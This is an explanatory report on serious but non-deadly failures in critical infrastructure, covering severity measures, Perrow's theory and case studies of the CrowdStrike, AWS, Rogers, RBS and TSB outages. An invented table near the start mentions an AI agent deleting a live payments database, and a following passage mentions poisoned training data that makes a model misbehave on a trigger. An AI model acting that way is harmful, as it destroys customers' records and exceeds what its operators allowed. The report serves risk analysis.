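# Serious but non-deadly AI failures in critical infrastructure

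## Which AI failures are serious without being deadly?

A fault in a large bank's computers leaves its customers unable to pay rent or receive wages for four days. Landlords charge late fees, some employers hand out cash, and shops lose sales. Nobody dies, and the payments go through on the fifth day. Failures like this happened long before banks used AI, and AI did not cause most of the large outages on record. But banks, telephone companies and cloud providers (firms that rent out computing over the internet) increasingly use AI to write software, watch for faults and make changes. This raises the question of how often AI will cause such failures, and how large they could become.

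Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety, the economy or security, such as payments, power, telecoms and air traffic control. Official definitions differ mainly in wording. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* quotes a 2001 US statute that covers systems "so vital" that losing them would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the economy or public health. The European Union lists sectors in a 2022 directive, and *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) counts eleven, including banking, energy, drinking water and digital infrastructure.

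The four-day bank outage is a mid-severity failure, meaning one that disrupts many people or costs very large sums, but causes few or no deaths and leaves damage that engineers can repair within days or weeks. A catastrophic scenario involves mass deaths or a lasting loss of society's ability to recover or to control its AI systems. The line between the two is not perfectly sharp, since a long loss of power or hospital computers can kill people indirectly.

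Official definitions don't fit this middle range well. In *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, written for the OECD, Perset and Aranda (2024) set out a scale that runs from an AI incident to a serious AI incident to an AI disaster, which disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. Any disruption of critical infrastructure that an AI system causes, directly or indirectly, is an AI incident. To count as serious on that ground, the disruption must be "serious and irreversible". A bank outage that ends on the fifth day does not meet that test because it can be reversed. It might still count as serious harm to property, which includes financial losses, so the same event could be classified at either level. Perset and Aranda leave that judgement to each jurisdiction, and laws set their own thresholds.

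### Measuring severity

Five measures together give a fair picture of a failure's severity: the number of people affected, the duration, the money lost, the availability of a substitute, and whether the damage is reversible. All but the availability of a substitute have counterparts in the dimensions of harm that Perset and Aranda list, which come from more than 30 frameworks and laws. Yet substitutes may matter most to a bank's customers, because a person with no cash and no account elsewhere cannot buy food, while a person with a second account is only inconvenienced for an afternoon.

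Multiplying the number of customers affected by the hours of outage gives customer-hours, a convenient measure that doesn't show how those hours are distributed. An outage that hits 2 million customers for 6 hours and one that hits 200,000 customers for 60 hours both come to 12 million customer-hours. Suppose that each customer has one payment due per week, at a random moment, and that every delayed payment goes out as soon as service returns. A week has 168 hours, so the short outage delays 6/168 of 2 million payments and the long one delays 60/168 of 200,000, which is about 71,000 payments in each case. Payments delayed by the short outage go out three hours late on average, usually still on the day they were due, compared with 30 hours late for the long outage. Total lateness is therefore ten times greater in the long outage, and lateness per customer is a hundred times greater because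 a tenth as many customers are affected.

Real harm probably rises even faster. Most people can put off buying food or medicine for six hours, but far fewer can wait two and a half days, by which time rent and wages have also come due. The number of people affected matters too, because when 2 million people lose the use of their cards at once, they all turn to the same cash machines, which run out of cash.

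Financial loss is the easiest measure of harm to exaggerate. The total value of the payments a bank failed to make overstates the damage many times over, because a transfer that is four days late still reaches the recipient. The real losses are late fees, interest, compensation, overtime for repair staff and the sales that shops never recover.

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) divide recovery into four layers: containing the incident, regaining control, restoring the technical systems and restoring society to its earlier state. They designed the test to help decide which AI incidents need an international response, but it also works well for a failure at a bank. Engineers may stop the fault from spreading, regain control of their machines and correct every balance by the fifth day, but a tenant who lost a flat because the deposit never arrived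 will still not have it back.

Existing records do not allow a simple count of past AI failures of this size. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) criticises current databases for lacking detail and consistent structure, and proposes adding a severity field. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which gathers cases from the news, has a severity field, but according to *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), it mostly covers physical harm, with grades such as hazard, injury and death. An outage that cost a billion dollars but hurt nobody would therefore hardly stand out.

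### Five ways AI can be involved

People use "AI failure" for quite different events. Two terms help distinguish them. An AI agent is an AI system that completes tasks by taking actions itself, such as running commands or changing software. A patch is a software update that fixes a fault, often a security weakness. The cases below are invented.

| AI's part | What might happen at a bank | Is it a failure of an AI system? |
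|---|---|---|
| An AI agent takes the damaging action | An agent with orders to clear out old files deletes the live payments database | Yes |
| AI wrote the faulty code | A coding assistant mishandles a date, a reviewer misses the error, and payments stop at the end of the month | Yes, along with a failure of human review and testing |
| The service depends on an AI model that fails | A fraud-checking model rejects every transfer, or goes offline | Yes if the model gives wrong answers; if its data centre loses power, this is an ordinary supplier outage |
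| AI changes how fast others must alter their systems | AI tools find security weaknesses so quickly that the bank installs a patch in two days instead of four weeks, and the patch breaks payments | No, only connected with AI |
| An attacker uses AI | Criminals write software with an AI model's help and lock the bank's records | No, only connected with AI |

In the last two cases the AI may have worked as its users wished. If so, the outage is evidence about what AI makes possible, or about the bank's defences, but it is very little evidence about whether AI systems are reliable. The OECD definition blurs this distinction because it includes harm that AI causes "directly or indirectly" and counts deliberate misuse as a form of use. This breadth is reasonable for collecting reports but makes the definition a poor basis for judging how often AI systems malfunction. The reporting form that Perset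 and colleagues propose is more useful for that purpose because it requires the person filing to state how the AI system relates to the incident, with options that include direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act and human error.

That form should include failures to act. Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish errors of omission, in which a system does nothing when it should have acted, from errors of commission, in which it acts wrongly. A monitoring model that misses an overload can contribute to an outage, just as an agent that deletes a database can, but it leaves much less evidence. Attacks on AI systems should also be treated separately from attacks that use them. If an intruder corrupts a model's training data so that a chosen signal makes the model misbehave, the AI system has failed, even though a person caused the failure deliberately.

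AI's role in an outage is hard to establish afterward. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies systems safety engineering to AI, treats accidents as the product of several factors combined, so looking for a single cause is often a mistake. Gomez and colleagues first test whether AI was a cause and attach confidence levels to the answer, which seems the right approach. Confidence can be high when an agent's own logs record the command that deleted a database. With AI-written code, investigators must trace the faulty lines to the tool and then ask whether a human programmer under the same deadline would have made the same mistake. For the hurried patch, they must show that AI shortened the deadline. A company's use of AI coding tools does not by itself show why its service went down.

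### How a small fault stops a whole service

Many outages begin with a latent defect, a fault that goes unnoticed in a working system until particular conditions trigger it. A program that mishandles 29 February can run without trouble for almost four years. Testers miss such defects because they try only the conditions they think of. AI-written code can contain latent defects too, and the delay between writing the code and the failure makes the origin harder to trace.

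A fault in one component may matter little if others can take over, but it matters a great deal when the component is a single point of failure, one whose loss stops the whole service. Spare systems do not always prevent an outage. In a common-mode failure, several systems fail at once because they share a weakness, a supplier or a component. For example, if three banks run both their main and backup systems on the same cloud provider, an outage there can stop all three in the same minute without any of them having affected the others.

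A cascading failure spreads from one part to the next because each lost component puts more load or bad data on the rest. For example, suppose four servers each carry 25% of a bank's payment traffic and can each handle at most 30%. If one breaks, the other three are overloaded at about 33% each. When another fails, the last two face 50% each and fail too, so a fault in one server stops the whole system. Cascades also cross from one industry to another, and Sharma and Pursiainen identify electricity and information technology as the hubs through which they tend to grow.

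Engineers usually fix a bad change by rolling the system back to its earlier working version. This can take minutes if only program code has changed. It is much harder once the faulty version has processed real transactions, because the old program may be unable to read the new records, and deleting them would erase customers' payments. Whether an outage lasts an hour or several days often depends on how cleanly engineers can roll back.

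### Perrow's "normal accidents"

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known account of why careful organisations still suffer such failures. He began with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where over half of the reactor core melted. As Perrow explains in *Accidents, Normal*, four failures coincided. Three had happened before, the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and the operators could have handled any one of them easily. Together, the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made things worse by following their training.

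Perrow traced such accidents to two properties, complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts interact in ways the designers did not foresee, and operators must infer much of what is happening from indirect signs. In a tightly coupled system, steps must follow a fixed order without delay, with little slack and few substitutes. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because someone else can take the class if a teacher falls ill. A dam is tightly coupled but simple enough to understand. In a system with both properties, small failures will eventually combine to defeat the safeguards, then spread before anyone can understand what is happening. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, even if they are rare. His list of systems at risk includes banking and finance, aircraft and hospitals.

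In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) reserved the term "normal accident" for system failures that happen even though everyone tries very hard to play safe. He excluded the Chernobyl and Fukushima disasters because managers had cut corners or ignored warnings. He said much the same of the 2008 financial crisis, in which tight coupling let failures spread but firms had disregarded years of warnings. By that standard, many software outages are not normal accidents. A company that sends an untested update to every machine at once has had a preventable failure, a type Perrow considered far more common. Calling such a failure inevitable would excuse its managers too easily.

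Proponents of High Reliability Theory reject Perrow's view that accidents are inevitable. They hold that training, learning from experience and a commitment to safety at every level can keep even dangerous systems safe. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against accidents and near misses in the US nuclear defence system and, according to Perrow, found High Reliability Theory inadequate. Sagan also argued that backup systems can do more harm than good, since each adds complexity. Perrow's own remedy was to build systems in modules, so that a failure in one part stays there. This makes systems less efficient, and *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) notes that decentralising a system loosens the coupling but adds complexity. For example, a bank that splits its payments between two cloud providers removes a single point of failure but adds a switching mechanism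 that can itself fail.

Most accidents, even in dangerous systems, stop well short of catastrophe. After the gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people by Perrow's figures, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that had the same potential to kill. Each time, the other conditions for mass death were missing, such as an unfavourable wind and a crowded neighbourhood without warning. The encyclopedia entry *Normal Accidents* describes how an oil rig, a mine and the lake above it interacted unexpectedly at Lake Peigneur, draining the entire lake in seven hours without killing anyone. A long run of non-deadly failures therefore does not show that a system is incapable of much worse, or that worse is coming.

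The case for applying Perrow to AI is mostly theoretical so far. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) summarises an argument by the researcher Matthijs Maas that AI systems are prone to normal accidents because they are complex and opaque, interact at high speed, and are built by developers who have several competing goals and are racing one another. On the same reasoning, giving AI a larger role in a system makes the system harder for its operators to understand. The argument is plausible, but how far it applies depends on how much control operators hand over. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues interviewed 32 people at 27 Australian infrastructure operators between December 2025 and April 2026. Interviewees at all but one of the operators reported that staff used AI tools without approval. They described people asking chatbots questions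 and handling the answers themselves. In this unapproved use, the researchers found no agents, no safety-critical deployment and no major incidents. The sample covers communications, energy and water but not banking, and it may miss what happens on the front line because most interviewees were senior staff describing their own organisations.

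## What made past software outages serious?

Most of what engineers know about severe outages comes from failures of ordinary software. Three outages are especially useful to study because they have detailed public accounts. The security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers in July 2024, Amazon's cloud business lost a key address record in October 2025, and the Canadian telecoms company Rogers lost its whole network in July 2022. None of the accounts describes AI as contributing to the failure. In each case the original mistake was small enough to describe in a sentence or two, and the damage depended mostly on where it happened and what engineers had to do to repair it.

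### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, watches computers for signs of attack. Each computer runs a program called a sensor, which CrowdStrike updates in two ways. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new versions of the sensor go first to the company's own machines, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers may stay one or two versions behind. Between versions, CrowdStrike sends out small files of rules for detecting new kinds of attack. These files contain data rather than program code, and in July 2024 CrowdStrike did not release them in stages. Customers also had far less control over when the files arrived.

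CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in the number of inputs. In February 2024 the company introduced a type of rule for detecting attacks that abuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to each other. The definition of this rule type listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. For almost five months the missing value caused no problem, because every rule of this type had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never needed to look the value up.

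CrowdStrike's tests missed the defect for the same reason, since all 12 automated test cases used a wildcard in that field. The new rule type passed a stress test in March, and the four rules that customers received in March and April worked properly. A checking program also examined each rule before release, but it was written for a sensor that supplied 21 values. On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more rules, and one of them required a specific value in the 21st field. Sensors that received it picked up an invalid address from memory just past the end of the list of 20 and tried to read from it.

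An invalid read in an ordinary program closes only that program. But part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the whole machine, so an invalid read there crashes Windows.

CrowdStrike released the faulty file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. The file could affect only Windows computers that had a recent version of the sensor and were online during that time. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number affected at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Microsoft attributed the wide disruption to CrowdStrike's use by organisations that run many critical services. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that the crashes grounded flights, took broadcasters off air and cut people off from banking and healthcare.

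Withdrawing the file protected computers that came online later, but it did little for those that had already crashed. The sensor loads early in start-up, so many machines crashed again before they could download the corrected file. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* offered a workaround for these machines. A technician had to start the computer in safe mode, which loads only the basic parts of Windows, and delete the faulty file, as GeekWire described. Unless a company's IT staff could automate these steps, someone had to repeat them on every machine, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. If each repair took 15 minutes, 8.5 million machines would need about 2.1 million hours of work, or roughly a thousand people working full time for a year. The true total was probably lower, since some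 machines stayed up long enough to download the corrected file and Microsoft published scripts to speed up the work.

More than 97% of Falcon's Windows sensors were online by 24 July, and about 99% by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). These figures overstate the speed of the repair because they include computers that never crashed. If a fifth of the computers had crashed, for instance, 97% online would mean that 15% of the crashed ones were still down nearly six days later.

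Neither CrowdStrike nor Microsoft estimated the cost of the damage in these accounts. The number of crashed machines is a poor substitute, since a crashed check-in computer can delay a plane while a crashed laptop may only disrupt its owner's morning. Any loss estimate depends on whose losses it includes. Insurance claims leave out uninsured firms and losses too small to claim, and surveys of large companies leave out public hospitals and small shops. Neither method counts the time stranded passengers lose. Estimates can also be too high if they treat all revenue from cancelled flights as lost, because an airline keeps some of it when passengers travel the next day.

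This outage could be mistaken for an AI incident because Falcon uses AI to detect threats. CrowdStrike says the faulty rules were separate from its AI features. The company has an interest in saying so, but the error it describes, a program reading a 21st value from a list of 20, requires no AI.

### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing from groups of data centres called regions. The most popular region, according to InfoQ (2025), is in Northern Virginia. Late on 19 October 2025, programs there lost contact with DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services rely on. The failure was in DynamoDB's entry in the domain name system (DNS), which turns names into the numerical addresses that computers use.

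AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how two automated processes emptied the entry. A program called the Planner regularly produces an updated list of addresses, or plan. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the newest plan into the directory. AWS runs three copies so that the work continues if one fails. That night two of them interfered with each other:

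1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use, then began to apply it. Unusual delays slowed it down.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one. It did not repeat the check it had made at the start.
4. The faster Enactor ran its usual clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. This removed the old plan, which was now in use, and left the address record empty.

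Programmers call this a race condition, a defect that appears only when two processes act in an unlucky order. The deletion also prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. Sagan's warning about backup systems fits the case well, since the race could not have happened with only one Enactor. Of the three outages, this one comes closest to a normal accident in Perrow's sense, although a second check just before each update would probably have prevented it. Everything AWS describes is conventional automation with fixed rules.

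Engineers found the problem within an hour and restored the record at 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, 2 hours and 37 minutes after the failure began. Customers could reach DynamoDB again by 2:40. But other problems kept AWS from returning to normal until that afternoon. Without them, the outage would have lasted less than three hours, overnight in the United States.

Much of the delay came from EC2, which rents out virtual machines (simulated computers that share physical servers). A management program holds a temporary claim, or lease, on each server and renews it every few minutes using DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was unreachable, leases gradually expired. Existing virtual machines kept running, but servers without leases could not accept new ones. When DynamoDB came back, the program tried to restore leases across the whole region, but there were so many that attempts timed out and went back into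 the queue, a state AWS calls "congestive collapse".

Waiting would not have helped, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose the program can complete 100 renewals a minute and each attempt expires after five minutes. If it works on 5,000 renewals at once, each would need 50 minutes, so they all expire and start again. If engineers admit 400 at a time, each batch finishes in four minutes and the whole job takes 50 minutes. AWS had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 a.m., its engineers limited incoming requests and began restarting some of the management machines, which cleared their queues. By 5:28, every server had a lease again.

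By then the system that connects new virtual machines to the network had a large backlog, so some new machines started without working connections. This disrupted AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across machines and stop using any that fail regular tests. The testing system was using new machines with incomplete connections, so healthy equipment sometimes alternated between failing and passing tests. Automatic safeguards removed working equipment from service, and the rest could not always handle the traffic. At 9:36 a.m., engineers switched off the automatic removal. EC2 was back to normal at 1:50 p.m., but some customers of Redshift, a data analysis service, waited until 4:05 the next morning for it to recover.

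AWS does not name any outside companies that lost service in its account. According to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025), the messaging service Signal was down for hours, along with Amazon's own video and music streaming. Call centres that ran on Amazon Connect lost calls, and callers heard busy tones or silence. Customers with copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, although updates to and from Northern Virginia lagged.

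### Rogers, July 2022

Rogers provides mobile, home telephone and internet services across Canada. Rogers (2022) told the Canadian telecoms regulator, the CRTC, that its network failed after an update to its core, the central routers that direct all its traffic. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for the CRTC, gives the fullest explanation.

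At 4:43 a.m. on 8 July 2022, staff tidying up the settings of Rogers's outer routers deleted a filter. The filter had limited how many routes, or directions for reaching other networks, those routers passed to the core routers. Without it, they sent far more than the core routers could hold. The core routers lacked a standard precaution, a cap on how many routes they would accept, and stopped carrying traffic within 15 minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service, most of them for about a day.

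Rogers allowed the change because earlier changes had gone well. It was part of the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade that the company had first rated high risk. The company's scoring formula lowered the rating as phases succeeded, and by the sixth phase it was low, so staff didn't have to test the change in a laboratory or seek higher approval. CrowdStrike made a similar misjudgement when it trusted new rules because earlier ones had worked, although at both companies the earlier successes involved different changes.

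When mobile service fails, the obvious substitute is a home phone or home internet connection. Customers who bought mobile and home services from Rogers lost them all because the services shared a core network. Xona did not consider this a design flaw, since many large operators do the same to balance cost and performance. Rogers argued in evidence to the Competition Tribunal that its other backup arrangements would not have prevented a double outage at any company with a shared core.

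Card payments failed because Interac, which runs Canada's debit card and bank transfer network, was a Rogers customer. Shops that had never dealt with Rogers lost debit payments, and a second bank account didn't help if it also relied on Interac. A post on the NANOG (2024) mailing list for network engineers describes Interac as "single homed", meaning it connected through one provider. The remark is secondhand, but it fits what happened. According to Rogers, many other major infrastructure customers had backup connections.

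Emergency calls to 9-1-1 failed even though the rival networks Bell and TELUS were working that day. A phone without any subscription can normally reach 9-1-1 through any active mobile network in range, as the CRTC's *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology* explains. But Rogers's radio masts kept transmitting after the core network behind them had failed, so phones did not automatically switch to a rival for emergency calls. Some calls got through on Rogers's older 2G and 3G equipment when the core briefly came back, and some newer phones searched for another network by themselves.

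Removing the SIM card, which ties a phone to its operator, could have given customers access to a rival network, but Rogers did not tell them this. Rogers also took almost four hours to warn the companies that route 9-1-1 calls. The public version of Xona's review blacks out the share of emergency calls that succeeded, and Rogers had no figures for failed calls from landlines. We therefore don't know how many people called for help and could not get it, which makes this the hardest of the three outages to grade for severity.

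Rogers's engineers also depended on the failed network. Their remote access to the routers ran through the core, and most of their phones were on Rogers. Almost five hours into the outage, the company was sending rival operators' SIM cards to remote sites so that staff could communicate. Engineers could not see the error logs at first, and they had made several changes that night, so they didn't know which one to roll back. They initially focused on the crashed core routers instead of the outer routers that were flooding them. Finding the cause took about 14 hours, and restoring service took another 12. In its August filing, Rogers (2022) said that it had restored mobile service first because it was important for emergency calls.

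### What turned small faults into serious outages

Removing the original fault was only part of each repair, and at CrowdStrike it was a very small part.

| Outage | Original fault | Time to find or remove it | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | A rule required a value that the sensor did not have | 78 minutes to withdraw the rule | Nearly 11 days until about 99% of Windows sensors were online |
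| AWS | Two automated processes emptied an address record | 2 hours 37 minutes to restore the record | About 14½ hours for most services, over 28 for some Redshift customers |
| Rogers | Staff deleted a filter | About 14 hours to find the cause | About 26 hours |

Five conditions account for most of the difference between a brief fault and a serious outage: simultaneous rollout, privileged access, hidden dependence on a shared system, manual recovery, and overload on restart. Three well-known outages show how each condition adds to the damage, and the repairs that followed suggest what would have limited it. Because these outages became famous for their severity, they cannot show how often the same conditions are present without causing harm.

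The CrowdStrike outage is the clearest case of simultaneous rollout. If the company had sent the July rule to only 1% of the machines that eventually crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. Machines crashed the next time Windows notified the sensor about a named pipe, so even a short pause would have exposed the problem. CrowdStrike now releases rules to a small test group and then to successively larger groups, with a wait between stages, and lets customers choose when to accept them. The delay lets attackers keep using a new method on machines that don't yet have the rule. That risk seems acceptable for the July rule, which was meant to gather information about possible new techniques, but it would be harder to accept during a fast-moving attack.

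Staging also works only if each group receives the same change, which was not true of the phases in Rogers's upgrade.

The CrowdStrike error could do more damage within each computer because the company's software had privileged access. Security companies have good reasons to work in the kernel, where they can see suspicious activity across the whole machine and catch malicious software that starts before ordinary programs do. Moving more work out of the kernel would limit the damage from a bad rule, but CrowdStrike argued in 2024 that Windows did not yet support this well enough. A simpler protection, a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of its list, would have prevented the July crashes. CrowdStrike added it afterward.

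The outer routers at Rogers could similarly disrupt the core, which accepted whatever they sent. A cap on incoming routes would have contained the mistake, and Rogers has since added this kind of protection. By July 2024 the regulator, the CRTC, was satisfied based on Xona's findings that the company had dealt with the cause, according to its *Telecom* letter (2024).

Hidden shared dependencies caused most of the harm in the Rogers outage, and they are harder to fix because each organisation sees only part of them. A shop can buy a second internet line, but it can't easily discover that its payment network relies on the same company as its first line. AWS also had hidden dependencies. For about an hour and a half, some Redshift customers in every region worldwide could not run queries, because the software looked up their user groups in Northern Virginia. AWS's support centre switched to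 another region as planned, but a supporting system then returned invalid account data, which locked legitimate customers out of the centre.

A second supplier helps only if it does not rely on the first. Rogers has since built a separate network for managing its equipment and bought backup connections from other companies. It also decided to give mobile and home services separate cores, which Xona warned adds cost and management work. That project was unfinished when Xona assessed it. Operators have signed an agreement to carry emergency calls from one another's customers during a major outage. Xona recommended testing the agreement under the conditions of July 2022, with the masts working and the core down, because a test with the masts switched off would not reveal the problem. Drills that actually disconnect a supplier are probably the most reliable way to find such dependencies, because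 they can reveal ones nobody knew about.

Manual recovery takes much longer when there are many things to repair. AWS's engineers had one set of address records to restore, and they did it in under three hours. CrowdStrike's customers had millions of computers to repair, often with no way to reach them remotely. If CrowdStrike's sensor had returned to its previous rules after two failed start-ups, many technicians could have avoided making repairs in person. Routers can have a similar feature, which restores the old settings unless an engineer confirms the new ones within a set time. Rogers had not turned it on, though Xona was unsure whether it would have helped.

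The clearest case of overload on restart was at AWS, where the rush to renew leases blocked the recovery for hours after DynamoDB was back. Rogers faced the same danger when millions of phones tried to rejoin its network, but it had learned from an outage in April 2021 to let them back gradually, and this part of its recovery went smoothly. AWS has since promised to test the recovery of its lease system at scale and to slow incoming work when queues grow long. When AWS held back requests during the outage, the affected customers saw errors for hours after the underlying systems could have served a few of them, but without those limits the queue would not have cleared that night.

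## How can a bank be shut for several days?

After an outage, a bank has to deal with every payment it missed. Most bank outages end within hours. Nine British banks reported at least 158 between January 2023 and February 2025, averaging about five hours each, according to Financial Institutions News' *Bank IT outages of over 800 hours in 2 years* (2025). Longer ones hit RBS and its sister banks in 2012, TSB in 2018 and Barclays in 2025. Neither the regulators nor the banks attribute any of these three to AI, but the outages are still a good guide to the damage AI could do, because a bank would face much the same repairs if an AI agent disrupted its payments.

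The severity of an outage depends on what the bank has lost. If only the app fails, customers can't see their accounts, but their cards may still work and their wages may still arrive. If payments fail, money doesn't reach people who are relying on it. Losing trustworthy records is the most serious, because the bank then doesn't know how much money each customer has.

### What a bank has to put right

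A bank whose payment systems have failed must work out every balance, process the queued payments in order without paying anyone twice, and check its records against those of other banks.

Engineers work out balances by starting from the last records they trust and adding every transaction since. Some of those transactions may be missing from the main system. For example, a cash machine may have dispensed £50 based on yesterday's balance, or a branch clerk may have written down a deposit on paper.

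The same payments can have different results depending on their order. Suppose a customer has £100 in her account, is due £2,000 in wages and owes £900 in rent. If the wages go in first, both payments succeed and she has £1,200 left. If the rent goes out first, she is £800 short, so the bank either refuses the payment or lends her the difference and may charge her for it.

Double payments happen when a system sends money but crashes before recording the payment, which then looks unsent. Engineers usually guard against this by giving each payment a unique reference number, so the receiving system can reject a second copy. But the number doesn't help if a customer sees an error message and enters the payment again, because the second attempt gets a new number. Some TSB customers paid twice in this way in 2018, according to the *Final Notice* (2022) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority.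 Duplicates also arise inside banks. A letter from Barclays to Parliament's Treasury Committee (2025) lists an incident in March 2023 in which two payment files ran at the same time, causing duplicates and delays.

Comparing records with other banks, known as reconciliation, catches many of the remaining errors. If one bank recorded sending £40 million and the other recorded receiving £39.6 million, staff must find the missing £400,000, which could be one company's payment or 200 people's wages. Staff have to match the payments one by one even when the totals agree, because a lost payment of £500 and a duplicate of £500 cancel out.

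### How one missed night becomes a backlog

Banks generally process many of the day's account updates overnight, including deposits, withdrawals, payroll and payments between banks. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2014) on the RBS outage explains that a program called a batch scheduler queues these updates and makes sure they run in the right order. The run is complete only when every balance is final.

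Suppose the customer with £100 uses the same bank as her employer. On Tuesday, the employer instructs the bank to pay her wages that night, but a fault keeps the wage job out of the queue. On Wednesday morning, the cash machine still shows £100, and her rent payment to her landlord, who uses another bank, fails.

By Wednesday evening, engineers have found the missing wages. They can't repeat all of Tuesday's run, because many of its jobs did finish and repeating those would pay people twice. They have to work out which jobs are missing, load those by hand and run them before Wednesday's jobs. Someone must then send the rent again, refund any charges and correct the interest on her account.

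How long other customers wait depends on the bank's spare capacity. Suppose it receives 10 million transactions a day, can process at most 12 million, and loses Tuesday's run. On Wednesday night it has 20 million to process and finishes 12 million, which leaves 8 million. The backlog shrinks by 2 million a night and is gone after Sunday's run. The time needed is the backlog divided by the spare capacity, in this case 10 million divided by 2 million, or five nights.

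The bank processes the oldest transactions first, so many of Friday's payments are late too, even though nothing went wrong on Friday. If manual repairs cut the bank's capacity to 9 million transactions a day, the backlog grows by a million every night.

### RBS, NatWest and Ulster Bank, June 2012

NatWest and Ulster Bank, both part of the RBS Group, shared a batch scheduler. On Sunday 17 June 2012, the group's technicians upgraded it. Monday's run was slow and some batches failed, but staff re-ran them by hand and finished that night. On Tuesday the technicians rolled the upgrade back, which did far more damage than the upgrade. The new version contained a patch that made it incompatible with the old one. The technicians had tested a rollback only from the version without the patch, and had not used a realistic volume of data.

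Many jobs now failed to appear in the queues. Staff loaded them by hand and had largely finished NatWest's Tuesday batch by Wednesday morning, but Ulster Bank's was incomplete. By Thursday, Ulster Bank was more than a day behind, so each new batch started before the last one had ended. Files from different days interfered with one another, which added to the backlog. RBS itself used a separate scheduler, but its customers were also affected because their accounts depended on payments and data from the other two banks.

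Most cash machines kept working but showed old balances. Some people could not withdraw their own money, while others risked overdrawing without knowing it. Some companies could not pay their staff. Card terminals in shops checked purchases against the same wrong balances, so the banks let debit card customers spend up to £200 regardless. This was a sensible compromise because it let families buy food that day, and the banks could recover any overdrafts later.

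RBS and NatWest had stable overnight runs by 25 June. Ulster Bank's scheduler did not work fully until 10 July, and a system for international trade took until 18 July.

The Global Treasurer's *Royal Bank of Scotland fined for 2012 IT system failure* put the backlog at 100 million payments within a few days. That figure seems high. RBS (2014) later said that its schedulers handled about 20 million transactions a day across the group's four banking brands. At that rate, a backlog of 100 million would require about five days with no transactions processed, but NatWest had largely completed its first missed batch by the next morning. The 100 million may include processing steps as well as payments.

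The FCA blamed weak management of IT risk and a narrow view of operational resilience rather than a lack of money, since the group spent more than £1 billion a year on maintaining its IT. Operational resilience is an organisation's ability to keep essential services running, or restore them in time, when something breaks. RBS had planned for the loss of a whole data centre but not for software failures, which are more common and can do as much harm. In 2010, an internal audit had identified the possibility of a batch failure. The auditors could not fully test the safeguards because staff had kept poor records of earlier rollbacks, but their final report didn't mention this.

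RBS has since given each of its four brands a separate scheduler and says overnight runs are now twice as fast. The extra speed may matter as much as the separate schedulers. If the invented bank above could process 24 million transactions a day instead of 12 million, it would clear the backlog from a lost night by the following morning.

### TSB, April 2018

TSB's customers could not reach their records after the bank changed computer systems, although the records were sound. TSB had separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but still rented Lloyds's systems. Its new owner, the Spanish bank Sabadell, wanted to move it to a British version of Sabadell's own platform. TSB transferred most of its operations and all its customer accounts over the weekend of 20–22 April 2018, and it could not roll back to the Lloyds system if the move went wrong.

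Moving customers in groups would have limited the damage. Computer Weekly quotes a description of an IBM project that opened a new banking system to staff first and then to selected groups of customers. TSB rejected a staged move because of the cost and the difficulty of working across two companies' systems. It also argued that customers would no longer see all their accounts in one place. These were real drawbacks, but they don't justify moving everyone at once without a way to return to the old system.

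TSB did some testing of the platform before the failure. TSB (2019) cites nine successful rehearsals and early transfers, and a pilot with more than 1,600 employees. But the bank did not test its two data centres running together under heavy load, because doing so might have disrupted live services. An independent review by the law firm Slaughter and May, quoted in Tech Monitor, found that TSB ran load tests on equipment that was already serving customers. The two centres should have been identical, but some of their settings differed. The FCA said the missing test would probably have revealed this.

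On Monday 23 April, only about 10% of attempts to log in to internet banking succeeded. On the mobile app, 65% to 80% of logins succeeded, but nearly half of attempted payments failed. The failure cascaded as customers switched to other services, adding to the load on each. Many phoned TSB, where a configuration error had cut telephone capacity to about a quarter of what the bank had planned. Callers who got through to the automated system waited about 90 minutes, and 70% gave up. Long queues then formed in branches, where card readers, cheque readers and printers were also failing.

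TSB's guides for handling incidents covered only the first 48 hours. Online services remained almost unusable until Thursday and unreliable into a second week, and the bank did not return fully to normal until 10 December.

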